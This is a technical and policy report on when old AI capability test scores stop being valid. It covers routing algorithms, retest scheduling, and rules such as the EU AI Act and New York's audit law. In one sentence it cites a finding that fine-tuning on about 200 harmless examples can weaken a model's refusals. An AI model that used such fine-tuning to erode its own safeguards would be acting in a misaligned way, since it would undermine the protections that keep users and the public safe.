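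*ReputationChain* (2026), a trust system for supply chains, lets scores drift towards a neutral prior rather than zero, because decay towards zero would treat inactivity as failure. Scores drift more slowly for a party with many verified transactions. A router shouldn't slow the drift in the same way for a large test that took place on a single day. If the laboratory had tested M on 4,000 bugs on 1 March, it would have known more about M in March, but no more about whether the holder replaced M in June.

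The half-life rule has a weakness of the same kind, because it shrinks every test in proportion. If the laboratory had used 40,000 bugs in March, they would still count as about 4,600 in December, and the router would believe it knew M's current rate to within about a point. A better rule adds a separate allowance for change:

effective sample size = p(1 − p) / (p(1 − p)/n + d²)

Here p is the old success rate, n is the number of tasks and d is the typical size of the change in that rate since the test. If d is 4 points, M's 400 results are worth 85 new ones, and even a million results from March would be worth no more than 107.

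Suppose M's true rate wanders a little each day, so that d² grows in proportion to time, and the operator sets that growth so that M's 400 results again lose half their value in 90 days. After 280 days, M's results are worth 97 tasks, compared with 46 under the half-life rule. N's are worth 297, and both models come out at 72%. The half-life rule puts N about three points ahead on day 280, even though both rules give M's results the same weight on day 90.

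### Discounting by events instead of age

A more basic objection is that age isn't evidence of change. Suppose M's weights are public and a customer runs M on its own machines, with the same weights, serving software and harness as in March. The 78% is as good a guide to M's work on that kind of bug in December as it was in March. Under the half-life rule, the router nevertheless marks M down to 69% and sends the bugs to N. If the true repair rates are 78% for M and 74% for N, the customer gets four fewer repairs per hundred bugs.

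The objection is right about that customer. A half-life is an average over many models, some changed and some not, and is only worth using when there is no evidence of which kind the router has. The router should therefore base the discount on the available evidence. While the system recorded on the certificate is demonstrably the same, the results should keep their full weight. When the router receives evidence of a relevant change, it should cut the weight at once. The weight should decay gradually over periods when the provider could have changed something without anyone noticing.

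Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, proposes a strict rule for networks of agents that hire one another. If the provider changes the model behind an agent, all earlier evidence expires and the agent has to provide new evidence. Test results also expire after a set time, to cover unannounced changes. Mittal's argument is theoretical and includes no measurements of how well the rule would work.

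Complete expiry is simple, and it is sensible if a wrong choice could do serious harm, but for bug repair it discards useful information. In Xu and Wu's tests, scores typically moved by about 4 points from one version to the next, so after a replacement the old results are still as informative as a new test of 85 tasks. Trust scores of the kind that Fan and colleagues audited moved by 8 points on average, so a similar old test would be only as informative as about 25 new tasks.

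The table applies these rules to M on 6 December, with the same prior as before. N's estimate is 72%.

| What the router knows about M | M's results are worth | M's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, serving software and harness all match the certificate | 400 tasks | 76% |
| The holder has replaced M once; versions typically differ by 4 points | 85 tasks | 71% |
| The holder has replaced M; the router follows Mittal's rule | 0 tasks | 60% |
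| Nothing since March; 90-day half-life | 46 tasks | 69% |

As the last row shows, the 90-day half-life gives M's results less weight when the router has received no update than when it has received notice that the holder replaced M. By day 280, any half-life shorter than about 125 days has this effect. The lower weight could be justified if the holder might have replaced M several times, but otherwise the operator should set a minimum weight.

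It is better still for the operator to estimate the chance of a hidden replacement. If the operator thinks there is an even chance that the holder has replaced M since March, the average d² is half of 4², and M's results count as about 140 tasks. M's estimate is then 73%, slightly higher than N's.

A change should reduce the weight only of the results it could affect, so a new biology filter is no reason to discount a score for Python repairs. A successful anchor check can justify slower decay, but the router shouldn't treat the old score as new, because a small check can miss a drop of several points. A frozen model can still face new kinds of bug, so the router should gradually discount even the self-hosted M's score if the customer's work is changing.

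Researchers have studied the same choice in bandit problems, where someone repeatedly picks one of several options and sees the result only of the option picked. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (2019) separates methods that steadily forget old results from methods that look for a change and then start again. For steady forgetting, it cites a formula that sets the fraction of weight kept after each request at

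γ = 1 − √(number of changes / number of requests) / 4

With four changes in 10,000 requests, γ is 0.995 and the half-life is about 140 requests. But the operator would have to know the number of changes in advance. Keeping old scores at full weight doesn't solve the problem either. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) proves that a method that learns about as fast as possible when nothing changes can lose almost in proportion to the number of requests when something does.

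### Avoiding an uncertain model, or trying it

With the 90-day half-life, M's 95% interval runs from about 59 to 78% and N's from about 67 to 77%. A cautious router compares the lower ends and chooses N, while an optimistic router compares the upper ends and chooses M, because M might be better and using it is the way to find out.

*Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) studies a learner that, like a router with an old score, starts with old data and then collects its own. Caution is better when few decisions remain, because an optimistic router with one request left would send it to the least-tested model, and no later request could benefit from the result. Optimism is better over a long period, because a cautious router may never discover that a little-tested model is the best one. The paper's algorithm starts cautiously, becomes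 more optimistic as requests accumulate, and does nearly as well as the better of the two approaches at any point.

Suppose the router tries M on 100 bugs. On current estimates, this yields about three fewer repairs than using N would. If M repairs at least 76 of the bugs, its estimated repair rate overtakes N's. If M's true rate is still 78%, it has about a 73% chance of reaching 76, and switching to M then gains about six repairs per hundred bugs. A router that handles 1,000 bugs a day would make up the lost repairs on the first day after switching, but one with only 100 bugs left should use N.

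The trial also requires someone to grade the repairs. If a bad repair could do damage before anyone noticed it, the router should avoid M until it is retested, or run M on copies of the bugs and discard its answers after grading.

A router that always avoids uncertain models stops learning about them. Chard and colleagues simulated a network in which some agents always gave wrong answers, and measured how well the ratings identified those agents on a scale where 1 is perfect. The ratings scored 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they favoured partners with high scores. When agents used only partners above a fixed score and confidence level, the result fell to 0.07, because the bad agents were rarely called and so rarely reported. A good model with a poor old score would also get few calls, leaving the router little evidence to correct the score. Sending M even 2% of 1,000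 daily bugs would give the router 20 new results a day.

### ParetoBandit

*Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, lists staleness as one of four ways that routers fail: a router trained on a fixed set of models goes out of date as providers add, remove and update them. Taberner-Miller (2026), in *ParetoBandit*, describes an open-source router that keeps learning from the requests it sends. For each request it predicts every model's quality from features of the prompt, and picks the model with the highest value of

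predicted quality + α × √v − cost penalty

where v is the variance of the prediction and α sets how much the router favours uncertain models. The cost penalty rises when the router spends more than its budget.

ParetoBandit discounts older results by the number of requests since they were recorded, instead of by days. Each request multiplies their weight by 0.997, which gives a half-life of about 231 requests and leaves 5% of the weight after 1,000. A router that handles 1,000 bugs a day would halve the weight of its evidence every five and a half hours, while one that handles 10 a day would take 23 days. This setting suits a router that grades its own traffic continuously, but on a busy router it would almost immediately erase the result on a certificate that a laboratory renews twice a year.

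When a model receives no requests, its predicted quality stays the same and only the variance of that prediction grows. ParetoBandit divides the variance by 0.997 raised to the number of requests that have gone to other models since the model was last used, so the variance doubles after about 231 requests. It stops growing at 200 times its original value, after about 1,760 requests, when the bonus for uncertainty is roughly 14 times its starting size. Without this cap, the bonus would eventually outweigh any price, and the router would have to pick an expensive model merely because that model hadn't been used for a long time.

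The operator can also load earlier test results as a prior and choose how many observations they count as. The default is 1,164, which Taberner-Miller derived by requiring that 500 new requests be enough to outweigh the prior. Taberner-Miller also tested several kinds of bad prior at strengths of 10, 100 and 1,000, and measured regret, the total quality lost compared with always choosing the best model for each prompt. A router with no prior had a median regret of 78.2.

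| Prior | Worth 10 observations | Worth 100 | Worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative past results | 65.2 | 61.9 | 55.5 |
| Best and worst models swapped | 78.2 | 89.9 | 106.9 |

Priors from a single subject, such as school mathematics, also did better at every strength than no prior. An old certificate is therefore likely to help even if it doesn't fit the router's work perfectly. It does harm when the models' ranking has reversed since the test and the router still gives the old ranking a lot of weight. These results are a good reason to lower the weight of old scores instead of deleting them.

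Taberner-Miller then simulated a silent fall in quality over three periods of 608 requests each. The router chose among Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Large and Gemini-2.5-Pro, whose prices differ by a factor of about 530. In the second period, Mistral-Large's quality score dropped by about 18%, to 0.75, while its price stayed the same. In the third, its quality returned to normal. With a moderate budget, Mistral-Large's share of traffic fell from 71% to 50% after the drop, but rose only to 54% after the recovery.

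The router was slow to return to Mistral partly because the bad results still had about 16% of their weight 608 requests later, and partly because it was sending Mistral fewer of the requests that could have shown the improvement. The cost penalty also offset some of the bonus for uncertainty. Average quality in the third period was 97.5% of its level in the first, which Taberner-Miller counts as full recovery, but Mistral's share of traffic had regained only 4 of the 21 points it lost.

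The router took longer to recover from larger drops. Within 608 requests, it recovered to 97% of its original quality only if the drop was no more than about 17% of that quality, measured slightly differently from the 18% above. With 1,216 requests, it could recover from a drop of about 30%. If the provider announced that it had fixed the fault, the router could shorten the wait by immediately discarding the results from the faulty period and sending Mistral a trial batch.

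A test in which nothing changes can't show the benefit of forgetting. When Taberner-Miller tuned the router for stable conditions alone, the best setting was no forgetting. A setting of 0.997 lowered performance under those conditions by only about 0.08%, and it let the router adapt faster when conditions changed. All of these results come from replaying stored answers to public benchmark questions, with another AI model's grades for those answers. A live router would get its grades late, for only some requests, and with more errors.

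### DR-SPARSE

In *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets*, Lee and Wong (2026) handle the results that a router doesn't collect differently. Their router, DR-SPARSE, sets aside a random share of requests as an audit stream and runs each one on every approved model. M would then keep getting new results even if the router sent all its ordinary work to N. Because the models get the same prompts, the operator can also tell whether M has become worse or has only been receiving harder bugs.

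DR-SPARSE learns only from audits within a rolling window of recent requests. Its predictions have two sources of error. Sampling error is proportional to 1/√(ρW), where W is the length of the window and ρ is the share of requests audited. Error from out-of-date results grows with the amount of change inside the window. With a window of 700 requests and an audit rate of 28%, DR-SPARSE would estimate M's success rate from about 196 bugs, with a standard error of 3.0 points. Doubling the window would reduce the standard error to 2.1 points, but after an update, results from the old M would stay in the calculation for 1,400 requests instead of 700.

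The best window length depends on how much the models change. Under Lee and Wong's formula, if the models change eight times as much, the window should be a quarter as long. Auditing more bugs reduces the sampling error without keeping older results, but every audited bug has to run on all the models. A router with 1,000 bugs a day and two models would make 280 extra runs a day if it audited 28% of the bugs. If it audited 1%, it would make only 10 extra runs a day but would need 40 days to collect 400 results.

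DR-SPARSE describes each request by many features but uses only the few that best predict quality, because a short window doesn't hold enough results to estimate the effect of all of them.

For ordinary requests, the router pessimistically subtracts a margin of error from each model's predicted quality and adds one to its predicted cost. A model with little recent evidence must therefore do well in the audits before it gets much ordinary traffic. This pessimism would be dangerous in a router like ParetoBandit, which learns about a model only by using it, but here the audits continue regardless of which models the router selects.

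Lee and Wong tested DR-SPARSE only on synthetic data, with 4,800 requests, four invented types of model and abrupt changes after requests 1,600 and 3,200. They compared its total quality with that of a router that always knew every model's true quality and cost.

| Router | Share of the all-knowing router's total |
|---|---|
| Rolling window, few features (DR-SPARSE) | 97.6% |
| Full history, few features | 97.6% |
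| Rolling window, all features | 97.4% |
| Frozen after the first 400 requests | 96.9% |

Forgetting brought no measurable gain overall. The router with the full history reacted more slowly after the second change, but its total was within the margin of error of DR-SPARSE's. Continuing to learn helped, but by less than one percentage point compared with the frozen router. With 28% of requests audited, perhaps new results arrived fast enough to outweigh the old ones. Lee and Wong acknowledge that the simulation can't show how large the gains would be with real language models, where changes may be gradual and graders make mistakes.

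### The unavoidable cost of keeping up

No choice of window removes the trade-off. In *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, Mendelson and Tadmor (2025) prove this limit for a standard optimistic method that uses only recent results. For any window length, its total loss can grow at least as fast as the two-thirds power of the number of requests, even if at most one change ever occurs. Other methods can keep the loss close to the square root of that number. At these rates, eight times as many requests would mean four times the loss for the windowed method and about three times the loss for the others.

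With a short window, the router keeps discarding results that are still accurate and has to collect them again. A long window creates what Mendelson and Tadmor call belief inertia. Suppose N consistently repairs half of the bugs of some kind, and M failed on all 50 that it tried. If an update then lets M repair every bug of that kind, a router that averages all of M's results needs 50 straight successes before M's average reaches N's.

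Li and Li (2025) prove in *Near-Optimal Online Deployment and Routing for Streaming LLMs* that when new models keep arriving, no routing method can guarantee that its total loss, compared with a router that always knows the best choice, grows more slowly than the two-thirds power of the number of requests. In the worst case, serving eight times as many requests means at least about four times the total loss, so the loss per request falls by about half at most. The bound holds even if the router can use every model and change its choice at every request. Li and Li also give a method that comes close to this bound.

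The proof divides the requests into periods. In each period a different model is slightly better than the rest, and the period ends before any router could reliably work out which one. The models' performance then changes, so what the router learned is out of date. With a million requests, the best model's advantage in this worst case would be only about one percentage point, leaving aside constants that the theorem doesn't specify.

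The theorem assumes that the router learns only from the requests it sends, but a certificate adds outside results. A test on 400 bugs is too small to detect a one-point advantage, so it wouldn't help much in the worst case. But if a new model repairs 90% of the bugs, and M and N repair about 75%, a fresh certificate lets the router switch without first using hundreds of its own requests to measure the difference.

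## Deciding when a new test is due

A fresh certificate can save a router hundreds of trial requests, but someone has to pay for the test. An issuer can retest at fixed intervals or after an event such as a new model version. Scheduled tests, like expiry dates, also catch changes that nobody announced, while event-triggered tests, like revocation notices, are faster if someone reports the event.

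### The best fixed interval

Suppose a test of M costs c dollars and harmful changes occur at random, at an average rate of λ per day. Each one costs a customer L dollars a day until a test reveals it. Testing every T days costs c/T a day. A harmful change can come at any point between two tests, so it goes unnoticed for T/2 days on average, and the expected loss is λLT/2 a day. The total daily cost is

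c/T + λLT/2

This is lowest where its slope, −c/T² + λL/2, is zero, so the best interval is

T = √(2c/(λL))

If the laboratory's 400 bugs cost $1.50 each to run, c is $600. Say a harmful change comes once every 360 days and lowers M's success rate by four points. After such a change, a customer who sends M 500 bugs a day and pays $10 in staff time for each failed repair loses 500 × 0.04 × $10 = $200 a day. The best interval is √(2 × 600 × 360/200), or about 46 days. At that interval, tests and unnoticed changes each cost about $13 a day.

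The customer can only guess λ, but a bad guess raises the total cost only modestly. If the true rate is four times the guess, the interval is twice as long as it should be, and the total cost is 25% above the minimum.

The formula assumes that the interval is short compared with the time between changes. Otherwise two harmful changes may fall between the same two tests, and the formula counts the loss twice. The error is small here, since an exact calculation gives 49 days instead of 46. At $10,000 per test, the formula gives 190 days and the exact calculation gives 234. If the loss were only $1 a day, the formula would give an interval of 657 days, but no schedule would be worth paying for, because finding and fixing a fault would save $1 a day for 360 days on average, which is less than the $600 cost of a test.

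The formula also assumes that a test never misses a harmful change. A re-test on M's 400 bugs has only about an 80% chance of detecting a four-point fall. If each later test has the same chance of detecting a fall that earlier tests missed, the average delay rises from T/2 to 3T/4, and the best interval shrinks to 38 days.

Cheaper checks can run more often. Suppose a $50 run of the anchor tasks catches only severe faults, which cost $1,000 a day and occur once every 720 days. The formula gives an interval of 8.5 days, so the customer could run the anchor tasks about once a week and the full test every six weeks.

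### Adding event triggers

Harmful changes often come in clusters. In spring 2026, for example, three reached Claude Code within six weeks. A customer who hears of a change therefore has good reason to test before the next scheduled date.

How much this helps depends on what the provider announces. The table keeps the same costs and assumes that M's provider announces four changes every 360 days. In the first three rows, the provider announces only half of the harmful changes.

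| When the customer tests M | Tests, per day | Unnoticed changes, per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 46 days | $13 | $13 | $26 |
| After each announcement | $7 | $25 | $32 |
| After each announcement and every 66 days | $16 | $7 | $23 |
| After each announcement, if the provider announces every harmful change | $7 | $0 | $7 |

Testing only after announcements works poorly because a hidden change goes untested for about 90 days, until the next announced one. Adding a test every 66 days cuts that delay to about 26 days. This combination costs only about $3 a day less than the schedule alone, because most announced changes are harmless and each costs $600 to test. If the provider announced more than about six changes every 360 days, the combination would cost more than the schedule alone. The customer would then do better to run the anchor tasks after a minor announcement, and the full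 test only if the anchor tasks raise an alarm. If the provider disclosed every harmful change, this customer would save about $16 a day compared with the combination.

### Yearly audits in New York City and Illinois

New York City's Local Law 144 sets a fixed interval for bias audits of AI hiring tools. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), says employers may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The rule text in ETO AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* also bars them from continuing to use a tool once its latest audit is more than a year old.

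The deadline applies even if nobody has noticed a problem. But an audit from 1 March still counts after the vendor replaces the model on 2 March, unless the city treats a tool with a new model as a new tool. If harmful changes happen once every 360 days on average, there is a 64% chance of at least one during the year. If such a change causes a loss of $200 a day, a yearly interval would be best only if each audit cost about $19,000.

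An independent audit may well cost that much, but a biased hiring tool could easily do more than $200 of harm a day. Most of that harm falls on job applicants, while the employer has to arrange the audit. An employer that counted only its own losses would wait too long between audits, which is a good argument for a legal maximum interval.

Illinois has also chosen a yearly cycle for independent audits of large frontier developers, which its law of July 2026 requires from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit of a developer can remain current after the developer replaces a model, but a customer still needs a separate test to learn what the current model can do.

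### The EU's "substantial modification"

The EU AI Act relies mainly on events to decide when a new assessment is due. It requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems, which include hiring tools and some safety components of products. The assessment checks the system against requirements such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. Repairing Python bugs isn't a high-risk use in itself, but a product that used M to rank job applicants would be a high-risk system.

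That company would need a new assessment after a "substantial modification". *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that this means a change that the initial assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the system's intended purpose.

Schnurr's examples show how hard this is to apply. In one, a vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside a hiring tool with a newer version, and the tool's accuracy changes significantly. This may or may not be a substantial modification, depending on whether the initial assessment anticipated such updates. It is also unclear how to treat an employer that retrains the tool on the past year's applications or lowers the cut-off for its shortlist. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines.

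The Act's wording is open to dispute. The definition applies when a change affects compliance, but the European Commission's *Recital 128* refers to a change that "may affect" it, such as a new operating system. If the definition is read strictly, the company might have to test the tool to find out whether it needs a new assessment. A random sample of the original test tasks could often settle the question with little testing.

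A new assessment can reuse some earlier test results. Schnurr cites the Commission's guide to product rules, under which a manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification didn't affect. Those aspects are easier to identify in a machine with separate parts than in a language model, where further training can damage skills that nobody meant to change.

*Article 44* of the Act also limits how long certificates from notified bodies (outside assessors approved by a government) can last: at most five years for AI in regulated products and four years for the Act's list of high-risk uses. The notified body can suspend or withdraw a certificate earlier if the system no longer meets the requirements. Both limits are long for hosted models. Three of the four models Facchini audited in September 2025 were unavailable through the original route a year later.

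Many systems will never have such a certificate, because the European Commission's *Article 43* lets providers assess most of the listed uses, including hiring tools, without a notified body. A hiring tool that needs a yearly audit in New York therefore has no certificate to expire in the EU, although its provider must still monitor it after release.

None of these high-risk obligations applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date stays exempt until its design changes significantly, so its provider has a reason to call an update minor. A rule that requires reassessment after a certain event works badly if the party that would pay for the reassessment also decides whether the event has happened.

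### A compute threshold for fine-tuning

Under a different rule, described in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model takes on the legal duties of a model provider only if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Even then, the company has to document only its own changes and the new training data. The guidelines that set this threshold aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

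If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a fixed limit instead. According to the law firm Freshfields, this is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most advanced models, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The threshold doesn't apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that anything the original developer does to a model after its main training run is part of the same model's life cycle, however much the model changes.

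The bank that trained M on 20,000 examples of its own code would be far below the threshold. If each example has 1,000 tokens and the bank goes through them three times, it trains on 60 million tokens. If M's original training used 10 trillion, the bank has used about 0.0006% of the original computing power, and would need to train on more than 3 trillion tokens to cross the threshold.

Much smaller amounts of training can make old scores wrong. Cao and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples can be enough to weaken a model's refusals. Technology's Legal Edge, a law blog, reports cases in which fine-tuning on fairly small datasets quickly and materially changed a model's capabilities. The threshold is meant to divide up paperwork, and the Commission doesn't present it as a test of whether old scores still hold. A relying party that used it that way would almost never re-test a fine-tuned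 model.

The bank could still become the provider of a high-risk system without doing any training. Under the rule Schnurr describes, it would become one by using a general-purpose system to build a tool that filters job applicants.

### Approving changes in advance

Regulators can avoid some disputes about which events require a new test by agreeing beforehand which changes are acceptable. Article 43 of the EU AI Act does this for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. A change in such a system isn't a substantial modification if the provider specified it in advance and documented it in the initial assessment.

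For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application, describing the intended modifications, the methods for developing and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new application, provided it follows the agreed methods.

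M's holder could offer customers a similar plan. It might reserve the right to retrain M every six months, provided each new version repairs at least 85% of single-file bugs and 55% of multi-file bugs in the laboratory's test. M's September successor repaired 97% and 51%, so the holder would have to keep M in service, even though the successor's total score was slightly higher than M's. Each new version would still need a test, but the plan sets the passing scores before anyone has seen the results.

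A plan for updating one system can miss the effects on another. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set its alarm thresholds afterwards. An update to the first system stays within its approved plan and makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The second system now receives a different range of estimates than it was tested on, and its alarms may become less reliable although nobody has modified it. The issuer of the second system's certificate should therefore list a change in the first system as a voiding event.

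### Triggers for the most capable models

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code uses both intervals and events to decide when testing is due. Under the Future of Life Institute's text of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers run lighter evaluations at trigger points they define themselves, such as by elapsed time, training compute or wider user access. They carry out a full risk assessment before release and again when certain conditions arise, but needn't repeat the parts that are still appropriate.

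Those conditions are in Measure 7.6 of the code, which covers updates to the model report, the developer's written case that a model's risks are acceptable. The developer must update the report if it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined this case. Examples include further training, new tools, a serious incident, and advances in testing that cast doubt on the old results. The developer must finish the update before releasing any such change it makes deliberately. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model hasn't changed. The law firm Kennedys, in *Transparency, copyright, security*, adds that developers must review their overall safety framework at least every 12 months.

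The inclusion of advances in testing is important for certificates of inability, which a better harness can invalidate without any change to the model.

Developers' policies used to set numerical triggers for new tests. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required new tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for more efficient algorithms, and at least every three months. The October 2024 version kept the fourfold threshold but required new tests after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning progress, and OpenAI's first framework required them after every twofold increase in effective compute. The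 compute thresholds were meant to account for stronger models, while the time limits were mainly meant to account for better use of existing ones.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, replaced its thresholds with risk reports every three to six months and a further analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers every new frontier model, smaller updates that bring unexpectedly large capability gains, and deployment changes that make an earlier report inapplicable. Under these rules, a large gain can prompt a new review even if it needed little extra compute. The developer judges what is "significant", though outsiders could seldom check effective compute either.

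### Facchini's proposals

Facchini proposes three changes to fairness audits. Auditors should test whole classes of models instead of single models, every response should identify the model version that produced it, and a change of model should trigger a new audit. All three could also apply to capability certificates.

A class audit tests the same property across a provider's successive models, or across several providers, so that the finding can still apply after a model is replaced. In October 2026 Facchini tested six models on six start-up pitches and found a preference for founders from elite universities in 33 of the 36 combinations. An auditor could reasonably expect the next model to share this preference, but could infer little about its size, because the average ranged from d = 0.17 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.72 for Claude Fable 5.1.

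The preference can also change form. Among founders who received money, the gap between those from elite universities and those from other universities fell from €30,435 with DeepSeek's 2025 model to €9,403 with its successor. Between the same two models, the gap in the share of founders who received any money rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. An audit that measured only the amounts would have shown a large improvement.

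Other properties may not persist across a class at all, as Fan and colleagues found for rankings of truthfulness, fairness and safety. A class audit is most useful to a router as a prior, like the 60% success rate for comparable models, and can't replace M's certificate.

At half a cent per call, Facchini's 5,400 calls for one model and one pitch would cost $27, and the 194,400 calls for all 36 combinations would cost $972. An independent auditor's time would probably cost much more.

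Including a version record in each response would take a provider very little effort. Facchini wants the record to include the name the customer requested, the model that answered and a fingerprint, a code for the configuration that produced the response. The model's name would reveal a redirect like Google's at the first request but not a service change, so the fingerprint also has to change when the provider alters a filter, a default setting or the serving software.

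Providers have some good reasons not to describe every change. Details of a new safety filter could help people get round it, and details of the serving software could help competitors. A large service may also change so often that most notices would be useless to customers. An arbitrary version number would mostly avoid the first two problems, because it shows that something has changed without showing what. Separate numbers for the weights, filters, defaults and serving software would let customers ignore the changes least likely to matter. Attackers could still learn when to look for a new weakness, so a provider might reasonably delay publishing the new number after an urgent security fix.

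A version record can't show a change that the provider doesn't know about. Anthropic took weeks to diagnose its routing fault of August 2025, so customers would have needed scheduled tests even with a version record.

Re-auditing after a change also requires someone to announce the change. Facchini found no public contract that promises such notice, and reads the AI Act as setting no notice period for changes to the model inside a high-risk system. However, under the version of the Act that the European Union adopted in July 2026, the provider of a high-risk system and its model supplier must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A company that sells a hiring tool could ask for notice of new weights and defaults in that agreement, although a small company may not have the bargaining power to get it.

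Customers can depend less on the provider by sharing tests. If the laboratory tested M for 100 customers who would each lose $200 a day, L would be $20,000 and the best interval would fall from 46 days to about five. Each customer's share of the testing costs and remaining losses would be about $2.60 a day, less than the $7 that a customer testing alone would pay even with full disclosure. The laboratory would run nearly 80 tests a year, which would produce about four false alarms unless it used a sequential test.
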